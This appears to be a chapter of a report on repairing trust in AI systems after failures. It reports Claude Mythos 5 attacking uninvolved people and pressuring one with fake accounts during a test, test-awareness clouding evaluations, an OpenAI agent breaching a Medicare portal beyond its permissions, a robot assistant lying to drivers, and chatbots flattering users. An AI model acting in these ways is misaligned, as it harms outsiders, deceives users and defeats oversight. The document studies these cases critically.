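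The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, faced this problem after an incident in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to put pressure on one of them. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. AISI's *Incident Report* calls the test conditions "deliberately permissive", with open internet access and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Because the conditions were unusual, that rate is a poor guide to how often the model would do such things in ordinary use.

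Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

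Newer Claude models attacked less, but AISI found that they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If training explains it, the good runs are evidence about real use. But if the models attacked less because they recognised the test, even a long series of good runs should restore little trust, since the models may behave differently when they don't think they are being tested.

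Both could be true, and a model's remark that it is in a test doesn't settle the question. The model might notice the test and behave well for other reasons. It might also recognise a test without mentioning it, so looking only at runs without such a remark wouldn't fully solve the problem. Believing it is in a test can also make a model behave worse, as when Mythos 5 attacked while reasoning that its targets weren't real.

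Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. A model that finds bad excuses for thinking its victims are imaginary could find them outside a test too. It is reasonable to give good behaviour in the same circumstances less weight, since a model that behaves well because it suspects a test has given no sign of what it would do otherwise.

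The triage system is easier to check, provided that it receives only patients' records and can't distinguish a test from an ordinary case. The hospital could copy real patients' records, change only the age and see whether the ranking changed. An outside assessor could run the same comparison, giving the son evidence about the new version that didn't depend on the hospital's word.

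## Repair by the companies and institutions behind the system

If an outside assessor finds that age no longer affects the rankings, the woman's son might let the triage system rank him when he falls ill. He might still refuse to believe anything the hospital tells him, because it had kept the age rule from patients.

### Four things people can trust

An AI system usually has three other parties behind it that people can trust or distrust: the company that made it, the organisation that uses it and the regulator that oversees them. Trusting each one means expecting it to do something different. The son trusts the triage system if he expects a sound ranking. He trusts its supplier if he expects it to report faults, the hospital if he expects it to act on them, and the regulator if he expects it to step in when the others don't.

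One event can therefore raise one kind of trust and lower another. Suppose a health inspector finds the age rule, publishes it and makes the hospital remove it. The son now has reason to trust the hospital less and the inspector more, and his trust in the corrected system may recover. If a journalist instead finds the rule after three clean inspections, the son has reason to doubt the inspector too. People rely on many systems only because they assume somebody has checked them, so this loss of trust could spread widely.

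Surveys rarely separate the four. In *AI Trust Report 2026*, written for the polling company Morning Consult, Laughlin (2026) found that trust in AI was declining even as use rose. This could be because people find the products useful but distrust the companies, or because they feel they have no choice but to use them.

The four parties aren't always separate organisations, as these cases from 2013 to 2026 show.

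| Case | System | Maker | User | Overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian websites | Unreleased AI agent | OpenAI | OpenAI, in training and testing | Australian government |
| San Francisco crash | Driverless taxi | Cruise | Cruise | California and US regulators |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Risk-scoring algorithm | Tax authority | Tax authority | Parliament, courts, privacy regulator |
| Minab school strike | Maven, reportedly running Claude | Palantir and Anthropic | US military | US government |

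### Constraint and demonstration

Gillespie and Dietz (2009), in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, argue that after a serious failure an organisation has to constrain future wrongdoing and demonstrate that it is trustworthy. Constraints such as new controls, different incentives or the removal of the people responsible give people less reason to expect a repeat. The organisation can demonstrate trustworthiness with measures such as an open investigation, an apology or compensation, which give people a positive reason to expect good conduct.

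They divide the work into an immediate response, a diagnosis, reforms and an evaluation of those reforms. The diagnosis matters because organisations usually fail for several reasons at once, including leadership, culture and procedures. A hospital that fires the engineer who wrote the age rule has repaired little if its managers asked for the rule and would ask the next engineer for it.

Strict controls can make a company safe to deal with while making it harder to judge whether the company is trustworthy. *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (Malhotra and Murnighan, 2002) found that when a binding contract required cooperation, people tended to credit the contract rather than their partner. Similarly, good conduct under strict controls is weak evidence of how a company would behave without them. That may not matter to a patient, who needs only a company that is safe to deal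 with, but it does matter to a regulator who is considering lifting the controls.

### OpenAI's agents and the Australian government

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached medical records, and the government has since published the information the agent took, so the direct harm seems to have been small.

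OpenAI's handling of the breach did more damage. The company had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of past training runs, but told nobody in Australia until 10 September. It then emailed an address for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

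OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. That is a good reason for a short delay, but OpenAI waited a month and its account was still unreliable. In the email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, it said the model had retrieved credentials, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports. The first statement may have accurately described what the review had found by then, but Kwon conceded that an early and openly incomplete warning would have been more useful.

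The breach is hard to classify as a failure of either competence or integrity. Nobody told the agent to break in, so OpenAI's part looks like a failure to control it, which is a matter of competence. But the agent put finishing its task ahead of other people's permission, which is a reason to distrust it however capable it is. OpenAI also chose to disclose the breach slowly, and that choice is what people could most easily hold against the company's character.

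OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologised for both the access and the response. Kwon repeated the apology in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman declined to appear, so the apology received less attention than it would have if he had given it.

Others can check several of OpenAI's promises. It said it would notify affected parties at once, search its agents' testing back to November 2025 and monitor new training more closely. It also offered support to the agencies, offered Australia a share of a $1 billion cyber defence fund, and said it would set up a task force with independent Australian experts. By the time of the hearing, it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI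 grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known without the company's email. A company that cared only about its reputation might have kept quiet, so the disclosure is some evidence of good faith despite the delay.

But OpenAI was still deciding for itself what to disclose. Tilo (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches* that the company did not tell one affected institute until 24 September, because that incident had not met the company's own disclosure thresholds.

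On 10 November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for a regulator that could impose fines and for standards that would require rapid notice of such incidents (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). Six weeks earlier, he had called OpenAI "very constructive and open". The two positions are consistent, since a government can think a company is behaving well now and still not want to depend on it.

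Trust in the government was also at stake. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" and its later engagement constructive. It also found that the government's incident procedures, designed for malicious attacks, did not suit an incident like this one. An Australian could come away with more confidence in OpenAI's candour but less in how Services Australia handles its inbox.

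Polling by Roy Morgan, an Australian pollster, can't show whether the apology worked. It ranked OpenAI the country's 26th most distrusted brand in the year to December 2025. *Australians may love GenAI but we don't trust it* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI was 19th in the next quarterly survey. *Bunnings on top but Australians don't trust major supermarkets or tech companies* (Dobbin, 2026) reports that it was 12th in the year to September 2026, four places worse than a quarter earlier. The public learned of the breach only about a week before that year ended, so nearly all of the answers came earlier. OpenAI's ranking had also worsened by seven places in a single quarter before the breach happened.

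Roy Morgan's chief executive attributed the latest fall to worries about data use and privacy. She also mentioned the Medicare hack, but blamed it on ChatGPT, when it was carried out by a model that OpenAI had never released. Many people may make the same mistake, in which case a company apologising for an experimental agent also has to protect trust in a product that had no part in the breach.

A later survey wouldn't settle the matter either. Within a few weeks, Australians heard about the breach, the apology, similar incidents elsewhere and plans for a regulator, and no comparison group heard about the breach alone. Without such a group, a case can't show cause as an experiment can. The same limit applies to the other three cases. They can show which repairs an organisation tried and what it neglected, but not how much trust a repair won.

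### What Cruise didn't tell regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

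So far this was a competence failure that Cruise could fix. In November it recalled 950 cars for a software update meant to keep them from moving after a similar crash. By then it had lost its permits because of what happened in its meetings with regulators.

The day after the crash, Cruise staff tried to show officials a full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that connection problems had disrupted the video in some of the meetings. It also found that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that it saw only the part up to the first stop and learned about the rest from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars.

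It remains a little unclear whether anyone meant to deceive regulators. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel reported that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead them, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay $500,000. Intent may not have mattered much to the regulators, because they depend on companies to tell them about crashes and can't rely on a company that leaves out the worst part of one, even out of confusion.

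The accountant who denied a mistake and was later found to have made it lost her reputation for honesty in the same way. Cruise had less to hide than she did, because a human driver caused the first impact and a full account on 3 October would have left regulators with a software fault to assess.

Cruise did much of what Gillespie and Dietz recommend, though late. Its chief executive resigned, it dismissed nine other leaders, it published the law firm's damning report, and in 2024 it returned its cars to the road with human safety drivers. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing cost and competition, so nobody can know whether regulators' trust in Cruise would have recovered.

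The public's view of self-driving cars hardly changed. AAA, the American motoring association, found that 68% of US drivers were afraid of them in early 2023 and 66% in early 2024. Cruise's rival Waymo was giving more than 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and twice as many by August. AAA didn't ask about Cruise, and Waymo's figures partly reflect a larger service. Still, the figures suggest that a company can lose its regulators' trust without much reducing public trust in the technology as a whole. This is more encouraging than the experiments in which one AI's misconduct lowered people's opinion of AIs in general.

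### Apology and compensation in the Netherlands

Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of cheating on childcare benefits. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros over small errors, such as a missing signature. From 2013, an algorithm scored applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials who reviewed the high-scoring cases got no explanation of the scores.

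The algorithm caused only part of the harm. Officials also ran their own fraud investigations. For years, they and the courts read the law as requiring parents to repay everything if they got anything wrong, and a better algorithm would not have changed that rule.

In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, concluded in a memo that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't act on it. Parents who asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. At first, parents might have blamed rigid rules, but later they had good reason to think the state was hiding what it had done.

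A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte apologised, and the state went well beyond an apology by promising at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged, at real cost to itself. But parents had to apply for the money to an organisation under the same finance ministry. Thousands waited years for a decision, which gave them a second bad experience with the institution they had least reason to trust.

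Compensating people for old wrongs also doesn't stop a state from committing new ones. The tax authority stopped using the algorithm in 2020, and the Dutch privacy regulator later fined it for unlawful and discriminatory use of personal data. In December 2024, Palmen became the minister of state in charge of compensation. Her appointment gave the work to someone who had told the truth when it was unwelcome, though it could hardly prove that the ministry had changed.

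The measured trends are weak evidence at best. Statistics Netherlands found that only about 25% of people trusted the lower house of parliament in 2022, down from about half in 2020. Roughly three-quarters still trusted judges, although the highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019. The pandemic, a long struggle to form a government and rising energy prices could all explain part of the fall in trust in parliament. Rutte's party won the election of March 2021, two months after the resignation, so lost trust doesn't always show up in votes. None of these figures separates out the parents, whose trust the apology and money were supposed to repair.

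### Minab, where the cause is still in dispute

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that had been ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

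Each of those explanations requires a different repair. If the intelligence was out of date, the military needs fresher data. If officers ignored warnings, it needs to change how they make decisions. If they relied too heavily on the software, its design and their training may both be at fault. Without a public diagnosis, outsiders can't judge whether any reform fits the failure, and the second of Gillespie and Dietz's stages remains unfinished.

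The companies' statements leave the software's role unclear. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That may be right, but outsiders can't check it while the findings are secret. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part Claude had played, if any.

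Amodei's admission that Anthropic doesn't know how the military used Claude is probably more honest than a firm denial would have been, and it may improve people's view of the company's integrity. It does little for trust in Claude as part of a weapons system, because without that knowledge Anthropic can't promise that the military will use Claude safely next time.

The point about human decisions is also weaker than it sounds. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once, so this doesn't show that anyone approved the school in 86 seconds. But if officers did rely too much on the system, the AI could have largely determined the outcome even though a human signed the order.

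So three parties can each accept some general responsibility for safety without any of them being blamed for this strike. No published survey appears to measure trust in Maven, Palantir, Anthropic and the military separately after Minab. People would struggle to answer one because they don't know which of the four failed. Anyone apologizing could express grief, but they couldn't truthfully say what would prevent another such strike until someone establishes what caused this one.

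### Assessors inside the companies

In all four cases, outsiders depended at some point on what the organisation chose to tell them. AI companies have begun to let outside assessors work within the company, which could reduce that dependence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced such an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with four organisations.

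| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Company's power over reports | Can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish than it gives METR, so METR's terms aren't typical of its outside testing.

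The limits matter because people will often hear only that an assessor found nothing serious. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a company has a serious hidden problem, and that a free assessor would find and publish it 80% of the time. A report without such a finding lowers the chance to about 8%. If the company could remove half of the bad findings without leaving a trace, the same clean report would lower the chance only to about 20%. An agreed scope that left out half of the places where the problem might be would have exactly the same effect. (These numbers are invented, and neither company has said that it would remove safety findings.)

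Some redactions are reasonable. A report that explained how to get around a model's safeguards could help criminals, and companies have trade secrets to protect. A redaction does much less harm if it leaves a visible gap and the assessor can say what kind of information is missing, because readers then know that the report is incomplete.

Delay is a different problem. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for about a month before it told Australia. An assessor who had seen the review in mid-August could have pressed for an earlier warning, but a right to publish wouldn't have been enough if the assessor had agreed to the company's request for more time. A right to tell the affected party or a regulator at once, even when publication has to wait, would help more.

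Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the government officials who work inside large banks. METR is freer to publish what it finds, since US law keeps most of what bank examiners write confidential. But it is much less independent. A bank can't remove its examiners, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's agreement for its access. An assessor who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, even if nobody threatens to withdraw access.

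Examiners can also find a problem without getting anyone to fix it. According to the US Federal Reserve's review, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings against it when it collapsed in March 2023, even though its examiners had the backing of a regulator that could force changes. METR and the other assessors can publish what they find, subject to the companies' redactions, but someone else has to make the companies act on it.

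## Whether repair produces trust the system has not earned

A successful repair can leave people trusting an AI system that doesn't deserve it, much as most of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors left their money there until its last days. This can happen because researchers usually count a repair as successful if trust goes up. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023), for example, defines repair by its aim of raising trust, so a repair can succeed even if the person would have been wiser not to rely on the system.

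### Accurate trust and warranted trust

Trust is well calibrated, in Lee and See's sense, if it matches how trustworthy the system is, however people came to trust it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that people would trust the system less if someone made it less trustworthy.

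Their example is a user who trusts an AI model because it has a polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so the user will often be right. But the trust is unwarranted even while the model is good, because the user would still trust it if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same.

Trust can therefore be at the right level for the wrong reason, as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also points out. For example, the AI did improve after Pareek and colleagues' message about a fictitious update, but the message would have raised hopes just as much if the AI had stayed bad.

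Jacovi and colleagues propose a way to measure warranted trust:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Make the system better or worse.
3. Measure their trust again.

Trust is more warranted when it rises and falls with the system's real quality. It does this best when people use a system often enough to notice changes. The woman's son may deal with the triage system once in ten years, so he can't notice much himself. His trust can still be warranted if it depends on an assessor who would have found a change and told him.

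Jacovi and colleagues also insist that people state what they trust a system to do, which they call the contract. The son may have trusted the triage system to rank patients by medical need, while the hospital had built it to save the most years of life. Accurate scan readings would warrant his trust in the system's ability to read scans, but would give him no reason to expect it to ignore his age.

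### The argument against repair by words

Someone suspicious of apologies could argue as follows:

1. Trust should track trustworthiness.
2. Words change how people see a system without changing the system.
3. So trust that a system regains by words alone is unearned.

The claim that trust should match trustworthiness has exceptions among people. Parents may lend a teenager the car before she has quite earned that trust, because being trusted can make her more careful, and a hospital's managers might respond in the same way. But a triage system won't read scans more carefully because patients trust it, so the exception doesn't justify trusting the system itself more than it merits.

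A public statement usually doesn't make a system more trustworthy by itself, but it can lead people to change the system. If a hospital promises that a radiologist will check every scan, its staff and the local newspaper can hold it to that promise. If the checks then take place, they justify the trust, even though they might never have happened without the promise.

The larger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the son hears a rumour that the system denies beds to everyone over 60, and the hospital shows him that this is false. The hospital has changed only his beliefs, yet he now has good reason to trust the system more than he did. Correcting a false belief can restore trust that the system already deserved, even though it doesn't make the system any more trustworthy.

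Some words do this better than others. In the theories that Esterwood reviews, explanations repair trust by informing people, while apologies repair it by encouraging forgiveness. Forgiveness mainly concerns what has already happened. The son could forgive the hospital for the misread scan and still refuse to let the same software read his own scan. If an apology leads people to forgive, and forgiving leads them to expect better decisions, they expect more without any evidence about the next decision.

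Leaving distrust alone can also be unsafe. In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019) warn that people who trust a machine too little may stop using it, or do its work themselves while still monitoring it. If the triage system spots pneumonia that tired doctors miss, patients who avoid it could be harmed.

### An apology that helps and still misleads

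Suppose that 8% of the triage system's decisions are unacceptable. These figures are invented.

| | Unacceptable decisions, as users believe | Error in that belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scandal | 2% | 6 points too low |
| After the scandal | 20% | 12 points too high |
| After an apology | 5% | 3 points too low |

The apology brings people's estimates much closer to the true rate, so it improves calibration. But they now expect 50 bad decisions in every 1,000 when there will be 80. They have gone from overestimating the danger to underestimating it, which makes them less likely to ask for a second opinion or appeal.

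Whether people end up better off depends on what they would use instead of the AI system. Suppose patients can ask for doctors to rank them by hand, and they choose whichever method they think makes fewer unacceptable decisions.

| Doctors' unacceptable decisions | Better choice | Patients' choice after the scandal | Patients' choice after the apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Doctors | Doctors | System |
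| 12% | System | Doctors | System |

If doctors get 6% of decisions wrong, the apology leads to 20 more unacceptable decisions per 1,000 patients, even though it made people's beliefs more accurate, while at 12% it prevents 40. The apology does harm if the doctors' error rate is between 5% and 8%, helps if it is between 8% and 20%, and otherwise doesn't affect the choice. So measuring the accuracy of people's trust isn't enough to tell whether a repair was good for them.

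The true figure of 8% also depends on everyone agreeing which decisions are unacceptable. Suppose 3 of the 8 percentage points are misread scans and 5 are decisions under the age rule. People who accept the rule would count only the 3%. After the apology, they still think the system is slightly worse than it is by their own standards, while critics of the rule think it is better than it is by theirs. No single apology can give both groups an accurate view of the system, but the hospital could publish the two rates separately so that each patient can count the ones that matter to them.

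Neither group's trust is warranted if a hospital with a 30% rate would have sent the same letter and been believed just as readily. The 5% estimate came from the letter and was close to the true rate by luck.

### The apology that left out the lie

*Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023) examines a case in which people trusted a robot more because its apology contained less information. In the study, 341 people online and 20 in person drove a simulated car with a robot assistant, rushing a dying friend to hospital. The assistant claimed to have detected police ahead and advised them to stay under the 20 mph speed limit.

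There were no police. At the end of the drive, participants learned this and asked the assistant why it had given them false information. It gave one of five replies:

| Reply | Admitted the deception? |
|---|---|
| A plain apology for deceiving the driver | Yes |
| An emotional apology that asked for forgiveness | Yes |
| An apology explaining that it had feared reckless driving | Yes |
| "I am sorry" | No |
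| A message that the driver had arrived, with no apology | No |

"I am sorry" restored more trust than the other replies, though none restored it fully. Rogers and colleagues found this worrying, because people tend to assume that a robot's false statement is a glitch. An apology that doesn't mention lying leaves that assumption in place, so people treat an integrity failure as a competence failure.

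Participants who read one of the fuller apologies trusted the assistant less, but they had also learned that it would lie to them when it thought lying was for the best. Ranking the five replies by how much trust they restored puts first a reply that worked partly by keeping people ignorant of this. The gain in trust might not last, since people who discover a concealed lie tend to hold it against whoever concealed it, as the accountant found when the board exposed her denial.

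Among the apologies that admitted the lie, the one that gave a reason did best at repairing trust. This is more encouraging for honest repair, but lying to prevent a crash is a contested decision, and some of those participants may have agreed with it and had little to forgive. The study also doesn't show whether anyone would have followed the assistant's advice on another drive.

### Trust that doesn't respond to performance

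People may go on trusting a machine after it fails, even without any trust repair. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues in which a robot guided volunteers to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the door they had entered by, which was marked with exit signs.

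In the main experiment, all 26 people followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it navigate badly. Because the experiment varied the robot's performance, it comes close to the test that Jacovi and colleagues later proposed. By that standard, none of the people's reliance was warranted by how well the robot had guided them.

The groups were small, though. A result of thirteen out of thirteen is compatible with a true rate of about 80%, so a bad first impression could still put some people off. Following a robot is also not quite the same as trusting it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers considered whether volunteers knew they weren't in danger, were being polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the study.

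Robinette and colleagues found that only mistakes during the emergency itself deterred people from following the robot. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. In earlier computer simulations, however, people had refused to follow a robot that had already made mistakes. After a failure, people sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little, so anyone trying to repair trust should first find out which is the case.

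An explanation can increase this reliance. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people in a simulated evacuation were more likely to follow a robot against the crowd if it explained itself. That could save lives if the robot is leading them to a better exit, but could lead to deaths if it isn't.

Chatbots can gain trust by telling people what they want to hear. Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people in the fuller version of their research, published in *Science* in March 2026. In one, 804 participants imagined being someone whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel. Half then read an AI reply that agreed with the forum, and half read a reply telling them they had done nothing wrong. The second group rated the AI about 6% higher on both performance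 trust and moral trust.

This is better evidence of unearned trust than the live chats about people's own quarrels, where nobody could say whether the user had been in the right. Trust in the experiments depended on whose side the AI took, but there was no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the gap may come from people marking down an AI that criticised them.

The flattering replies also made people more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Some participants called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair". In the earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues report that people praised the flattering and the critical AI for objectivity about equally often, which suggests that they couldn't tell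 flattery from an impartial opinion.

People who thought a human had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought an AI had, but the flattery influenced both groups about equally. So people who report low trust can still be swayed by bad advice.

None of these participants had lost trust in the AI, so the experiments don't strictly test repair. But a chatbot's apology is often a kind of flattery, because it tells a user with a complaint that the complaint is right. That is especially risky after a contested decision. A chatbot answering for the hospital could tell the son that the age rule is unjust, then tell the younger man's family that it is fair. It might win back trust from both without either learning anything about the next ranking.

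The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates of flattery may not apply to current ones, but the commercial incentive for flattery probably still exists. Participants were 13% more inclined to return to the flattering AI, and Cheng and colleagues argue that developers therefore have little reason to stop the flattery.

### Whether anyone should trust an AI at all

One could object to this whole discussion of how much trust is right on the grounds that nobody should trust a machine at all. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) takes this position against a European Commission expert group, which had said that people should be able to trust AI technology itself as well as the people and organisations behind it.

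Ryan starts with the conditions that different theories of trust share. Someone who trusts a friend to keep a secret is confident that he will, believes he is able to, and is vulnerable if he doesn't. An AI can meet these conditions. But on two of the three main theories, trust also involves a belief about the friend's motive, either that he wishes her well or that he recognises he ought to keep the secret, and she may feel betrayed if he tells. Ryan argues that an AI can't wish anyone well because it has no feelings, and that nobody can hold it responsible for what it ought to do. On the third theory, trust is a prediction, regardless of motive. An AI can be trusted in that sense, but Ryan thinks the theory describes only reliance.

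Others reply that people can have "quasi-trust" in machines that seem like social partners, whatever the machines are really like. Ryan accepts that people feel this, but calls it misplaced and thinks it helps AI companies avoid responsibility.

This is partly a dispute about the word "trust". Even if the son agreed to call his attitude reliance, he would still have to decide whether to let the system rank him, and he could still rely on it too much or too little.

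Ryan's view matters more for the choice of repair. It makes sense to repair reliance with evidence about what the system will do, but much less sense to do it by persuading people that the system cares, because if Ryan is right, the system has no goodwill. Any repair that appeals to goodwill should come from people who can have it, such as the hospital's managers. This holds even for readers who think Ryan's definition of trust is too narrow, provided they doubt that present systems wish anyone well.

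In *From 'automation' to 'autonomy'*, de Visser, Pak and Shaw (2018) argue that people are moving from using computers as tools to having relationships with autonomous systems that act on their behalf. They therefore want designers to give such systems the ability to build trust and actively repair it, with the user's needs in mind.

De Visser, Pak and Shaw are surely right that a system which acts for someone over months will make mistakes and should be able to say so. If an assistant books the wrong flight, the user needs to know what happened and what else might be affected. That doesn't mean the assistant should try to restore a relationship. It could explain the error fully without any show of remorse, which would satisfy Ryan and still meet most of the need that de Visser, Pak and Shaw describe.

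In their later model, de Visser and colleagues propose that a robot keep track of "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that rises and falls with each interaction. A team with plenty of it can absorb a violation without much damage. That is often good between people, but with a machine it could make trust less warranted, because goodwill that cushions a failure also makes people slower to learn from it. For example, teammates who like a robot's jokes might rely too much on its directions after it misreads a map.

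### Lowering trust on purpose

De Visser and colleagues also want machines to lower people's trust when it is too high, which they call trust dampening. A machine might do this after a lucky guess or a mistake that nobody noticed. It can warn that it may do badly in the present conditions, express low confidence, state its limits, ask for help, or show people what its failures look like. Howard, who worked on both the fire experiment and the study of the lying assistant, similarly called in 2016 for robots designed to reduce people's trust when it could hurt them.

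The proposal asks a machine to predict when it is about to let people down, which can go right or wrong in four ways:

| | It then lets people down | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It warned them | They were prepared | It undersold itself |
| It gave no warning | It has to repair trust afterwards | No action needed |

De Visser and colleagues think that an unnecessary warning may do little harm, but that too many could leave people trusting the machine less than they should. A warning, like an apology, is also uninformative if the system gives it every time. When a chatbot ends every answer by saying it can make mistakes, the warning is true but doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

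Dampening is better suited to the misread scan than to the age rule. The system could flag a blurred image and ask for a radiologist. But the woman's age, 70, is not in doubt, so the system would have no uncertainty to flag when it applied the rule. To lower trust among people who would object, the hospital would have to tell them beforehand that age affects the ranking. That would reduce trust in the hospital immediately, which may be why the idea appeals more to researchers than to companies selling products. De Visser and colleagues' model is also theoretical, and they describe it as not yet ready to build into a robot.

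### Three questions to ask of a repair

If a repair shouldn't count as good merely because trust rises, there has to be some other standard. A reasonable one asks three things.

One test of a repair is whether it is true, including in what it leads people to believe. The driving assistant's "I am sorry" contained no false statement, but it left people thinking that a glitch had caused the problem. De Visser and colleagues' list of repair methods includes "gas-lighting", which they define as stating that no error occurred. If there was an error, gas-lighting fails the test, however much trust it restores.

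**Would the repair fail if the system had not improved?** A hospital can send a warm letter without fixing anything, but it can honestly publish a low rate of misread scans only if the rate is low. This test applies Jacovi and colleagues' idea of warranted trust to the repair, since trust will depend on the system's quality only if the repair does. Some repairs, such as correcting a false rumour or justifying the age rule, don't claim any improvement. For those, the test is whether the repair would fail if the system were worse than the hospital claims.

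The son has neither the records nor the training to count misread scans, but an outside assessor could do it for him. Without that check, he has to rely on the hospital's word, which he has reason to doubt.

| Repair | True? | Would it fail without improvement? | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am sorry" from the driving assistant | Misleading | No | No |
| Announcing an update that never happened | No | No | Only with access to the system |
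| A letter promising that a radiologist will check every scan | If the hospital means it | Not yet | Later, if it publishes the numbers |
| An outside test that changes only patients' ages | Yes, if the assessor reports it honestly | Yes, for the age rule | Yes |
| A justification of the age rule | If the system really follows that rule | If someone tests for other rules | The rule, but not whether it is just |

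Visible action, like words, can win trust that a system hasn't earned. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites evidence that people trust a robot more when it tries to correct its own error than when it does nothing, even if the attempt is imperfect. The extra trust may be justified, because a robot that notices its errors is better than one that doesn't. But if a useless attempt would have impressed people as much, they are rewarding the effort. Tests can also produce unearned trust if a system can recognise them and behave well only while it is being watched.

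The standard also implies when a system should try to repair trust. According to the University of Michigan, Esterwood recommends that robots master a new task before they try to regain people's trust, because they might otherwise lose it for good. A simpler reason for the same advice is that people are right not to trust the robot until it has mastered the task.

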